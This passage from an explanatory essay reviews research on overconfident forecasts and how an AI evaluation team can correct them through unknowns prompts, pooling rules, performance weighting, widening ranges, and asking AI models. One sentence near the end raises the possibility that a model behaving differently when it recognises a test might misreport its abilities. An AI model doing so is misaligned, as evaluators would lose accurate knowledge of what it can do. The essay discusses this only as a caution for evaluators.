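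Only asking people for a reason against their answer significantly improved calibration, which fits the idea that people already think of supporting reasons on their own. But the drop in overconfidence was small enough to be due to chance. Koriat and colleagues also had to exclude 11 of the 66 people in that group because they wrote only or mostly supporting reasons. A line on a form that says "consider how you might be wrong" probably helps less than asking for a written reason.

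In *Known Unknowns*, Walters, Fernbach and colleagues (2015) instead asked people to write down two pieces of missing information that would help them answer. Ana might write that she doesn't know whether the testers will let the model search the web, or how long it can work on each task. In an experiment with 254 people and four-choice questions, overconfidence was 23.5 points without a prompt, 17.2 when people gave reasons for an answer they had rejected, and 15.5 when they listed missing information.

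In the next experiment, with 250 people and randomly selected questions, listing unknowns cut overconfidence from 15.3 points to 6.8 on topics where people were normally too sure. It made little difference on topics where they were calibrated or slightly underconfident. The evidence for this pattern fell just short of statistical significance. If the pattern holds up, the prompt is better targeted than the analysts' course, which lowered confidence whether or not it was too high.

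People can't list unknowns they have never heard of. Walters and colleagues distinguish unknowns that a person would recognise if prompted from those that somebody would first have to explain. An evaluator who knows nothing about a new training method won't write it down, however long she spends on the form, but a colleague from another team might.

Neither prompt has been tested much on ranges, and Walters and colleagues only suggest that theirs might work for them. Some prompts about ranges have gone wrong. Hession and McCarthy urged people to check that they saw a 50% chance of the answer falling inside each of their 50% ranges. Most people who changed a range made it narrower, and the final 50% ranges contained the correct answer 25% of the time.

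I expect the unknowns prompt to suit an evaluation team better than most other remedies, because it takes a minute and works without data on past outcomes.

 The list is also useful later, since the team can check each unknown against what happened and see which ones it keeps leaving out.

### Pooling several people's ranges

Pooling combines a group's ranges into one without changing anyone's individual judgment. Park and Budescu compared several rules for doing this. The ranges to be pooled might be three people's 90% ranges for a model's score: 30 to 50, 50 to 70 and 70 to 90.

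| Rule | What the team does | Pooled range |
|---|---|---|
| Averaging | Averages the lower ends, then the upper ends | 50 to 70 |
| Median | Takes the middle lower end and the middle upper end | 50 to 70 |
| Enveloping | Takes the lowest lower end and the highest upper end | 30 to 90 |
| Probability averaging | Treats each range as a bell curve, averages the curves, and cuts off 5% on each side | 34 to 86 |

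Averaging people's ranges gives a range of average width, however much the people disagree. These three people would have got the same 50 to 70 if they had all given that range. But at least two of their three ranges must miss the score (unless it falls exactly on a shared end), which strongly suggests that 20 points is too narrow. The width of the averaged range doesn't reflect this disagreement. Averaging can still raise coverage, because errors in opposite directions partly cancel and leave the range better centred.

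Enveloping keeps the disagreement, but adding people can widen the range and never narrow it. Even with 20 people, only the lowest lower end and the highest upper end determine the result. Park and Budescu therefore proposed a compromise called Quartiles, which needs at least four people. Its lower end is the value that a quarter of the group's lower ends fall below, and its upper end is the value that a quarter of the upper ends exceed.

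The pooling rules were tested on data from earlier studies. In one, 33 bank traders and 62 students gave 90% ranges that contained only 33% of the correct answers to general-knowledge questions and 22% of those on economics and finance. Averaging and the median never got close to 90%, while enveloping overshot, reaching 100%. Quartiles did much better than averaging, and groups larger than four added little. In a second study, where students gave 80% ranges, Quartiles reached 81.5% with groups of eight, while averaging never passed 65%.

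The ranking changed when the individuals were better calibrated. In a third study, business students' 90% ranges for share prices contained the actual price 82% of the time before any pooling. Quartiles then made the ranges too wide, and the median did best. The right rule therefore depends on how overprecise the group's members are, and a new team doesn't know that. Quartiles is the better choice if its evaluators resemble the finance chiefs, but the median is probably enough if they resemble the AI Digest's participants. Park and Budescu suggest enveloping for very small groups.

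No pooling rule can fix an error that all forecasters share. The Forecasting Research Institute found that taking the median made forecasts considerably more accurate in its 2022 tournament, but the forecasters still underestimated AI progress as a group. Hypermind's pooled ranges missed three of the first six benchmark results. These exercises show how pooled AI forecasts perform, but not which rule for pooling ranges works best. The AI Digest survey collected over 900 ranges on seven questions, so researchers could compare the rules on AI outcomes without running a new survey, although seven outcomes would provide only weak evidence.

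### Giving better forecasters more weight

Each of those rules gives the most overprecise person the same say as everyone else. The mathematician Roger Cooke developed a method that weights experts by how well they answer "seed" questions, whose answers the organisers know and the experts don't. For each question, an expert gives a 5th, 50th and 95th percentile. These divide the possible answers into four regions, which should contain the truth 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time. The expert's weight is then:

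weight ∝ calibration score × information score

The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least as badly by chance. The information score is higher for narrower ranges. Experts whose calibration score falls below a cut-off get no weight, and the pooled forecast is a weighted average of the remaining experts' distributions.

Suppose Ana and Ben each answer ten seed questions. Three answers fall below Ana's ranges, three fall above them, and four fall inside, two on each side of her median. One answer falls below Ben's ranges and nine fall inside, four on one side of his median and five on the other. The calibration scores are about 0.002 for Ana and 0.68 for Ben. If their ranges are like the ones they gave for the model's score (50 to 70 for Ana and 35 to 85 for Ben, on a scale from 0 to 100), Ana's information score is about three times Ben's.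 Ben still gets about 99% of the weight, because their calibration scores differ by a much larger factor.

But if four of Ana's six misses had landed inside her ranges, two on each side, she would have got 79% of the weight. With ten questions, the result can therefore switch from one expert to the other, and the method needs seed questions whose answers don't all depend on the same surprise.

The main dispute is whether performance weights help on new questions. Early validation studies scored the pooled forecasts on the same seed questions that had set the weights, which favours the weighted version. The decision analyst Robert Clemen objected to this, and found much less advantage over equal weights when he tested the method on questions left out of the weighting. Cooke and others replied with larger tests that set the weights on some seed questions and scored the forecasts on the rest.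 Performance weights still did better in most studies, though by less than before. However, the held-out questions were still seed questions, and the questions people want answered may be harder.

An evaluation team can use unpublished results from existing models as seed questions, so it doesn't have to wait for new results. But the person who best predicts this year's models may simply be used to them, and may be no better than anyone else at predicting a model that works differently. Nobody seems to have checked the method against known AI outcomes.

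### Widening the ranges afterwards

A team with a record of past forecasts can leave its forecasters alone and correct their ranges. For each past range, it calculates how far the outcome was from the centre, relative to the distance from the centre to either end:

miss ratio = |outcome − centre| / half the width

A miss ratio above 1 means that the outcome fell outside the range. Suppose the team has 19 past 90% ranges. Ten contained the outcome, and the 18th-smallest miss ratio was 2.4. The team then makes each new range 2.4 times as wide, so Ana's 50 to 70 becomes 36 to 84. If the next forecast is like the earlier ones, its ratio is equally likely to take any place in a ranking of all 20. It therefore has an 18 in 20 chance of being 2.4 or less, which gives the widened range the 90% coverage the team wanted.

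For quantities that grow by multiples, the team should widen ranges on a logarithmic scale. Widening a revenue forecast of $10 billion to $25 billion by a factor of 2.4 on a linear scale gives a range that starts below zero, while a logarithmic scale gives about $5 billion to $47 billion.

Widening ranges by a factor based on past misses requires more outcomes than most teams have. With n past outcomes, even a factor large enough to cover the worst miss gives average coverage of only n / (n + 1). That is 80% for four outcomes and 89% for eight, so a 90% range needs at least nine. A team with fewer can estimate the factor by assuming that errors follow a bell curve, but the estimate will be rough. Even when 10 of 19 past ranges contained the outcome, the 95% Wilson interval for true coverage runs from 32% to 73%, which corresponds to widening factors from about 4 down to 1.5.

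Those figures also assume independent outcomes. With a correlation of 0.5, 19 outcomes are worth only about two.

A change in the pace of AI progress is a separate problem that more past data can't solve. Suppose the widened range of 36 to 84 was exactly right at the old pace. If faster progress then moves the centre of the likely scores from 60 to 80, with the same scatter, that range will contain the score only about 61% of the time, and nearly all of the misses will be above it. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast by October 2026, which would be a change of this kind. If progress later slowed down, a widening factor calculated from the fast years would make the ranges too wide.

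The statistician Leonard Savage warned that an expert who suspects that someone is adjusting their forecasts may start adjusting them first. If Ana knows that the team will multiply her range by 2.4, she may give a narrower one so that the corrected range is the one she wants. The team should therefore record and score both her original range and the corrected one.

Starting from the historical record is sometimes better than correcting someone's judgement. In an experiment by Brown, people saw years of past data for 14 quantities, such as consumer prices, before giving 98% ranges, and 42% of the answers fell outside those ranges. On 11 of the 14 questions, the range from the lowest to the highest past value would have contained the answer every time. AI scores usually rise, so the range of past scores would be unsuitable, but a team could use the spread of past yearly gains instead. This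 would give it a range to compare with Ana's before any of her forecasts resolve. The method has the same weakness as correcting her judgement when the pace of progress changes, and nobody appears to have tested either approach on a set of AI forecasts.

### Asking an AI model

A model can give a second opinion in seconds, but models are often overconfident about what they can do. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) asked models to estimate their chance of solving each of 1,140 programming tasks before attempting it. Every model overestimated its success rate, though most were better than chance at predicting which tasks they would solve. More capable Claude models were less overconfident, but the Llama and GPT models showed no such trend.

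The next experiment tested whether models learn from failure. Each model could accept or decline nine contracts in a row, earning $1 for each success and losing $1 for each failure, on tasks chosen so that it could solve half of them. Claude Sonnet 3.5 began to decline about half of the contracts and made more money, but on average it still put its chance of success above 50%. GPT-4.1 hardly changed. On longer software tasks, the Claude Sonnet models grew more overconfident as they worked.

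Those models are from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. But Kaddour and colleagues found the same fault in AI agents in 2026, so a team shouldn't rely on a model's own estimate of whether it can complete a dangerous task. A model that behaves differently when it recognises a test might also misreport its abilities.

Models can be well calibrated on other subjects. When Michael and colleagues asked models to guess people's age at death, the five reasoning models were 53.5% confident on average and had a 54.2% chance of being close enough. Life tables give the true odds for that question, and a model may have learned them in training, but no such table exists for next year's AI. Across all eleven models, overconfidence was greatest on the hardest version of the question, which required a guess within one year of the truth. Their stated confidence was 34%, but their actual chance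 of being right was about 10%.

A team can still use a model as one more forecaster, or ask it for unknowns the evaluators have missed, which doesn't depend on its confidence being right. The team can also build a track record much faster for a model than for a person, by asking it hundreds of past questions in an afternoon. Those questions have to be about results that were unpublished when the model was trained and that it can't look up, because otherwise it could give the answers without forecasting them. The team would have to repeat the test for each new model, since one model's record is a poor guide to how overconfident the next will be.
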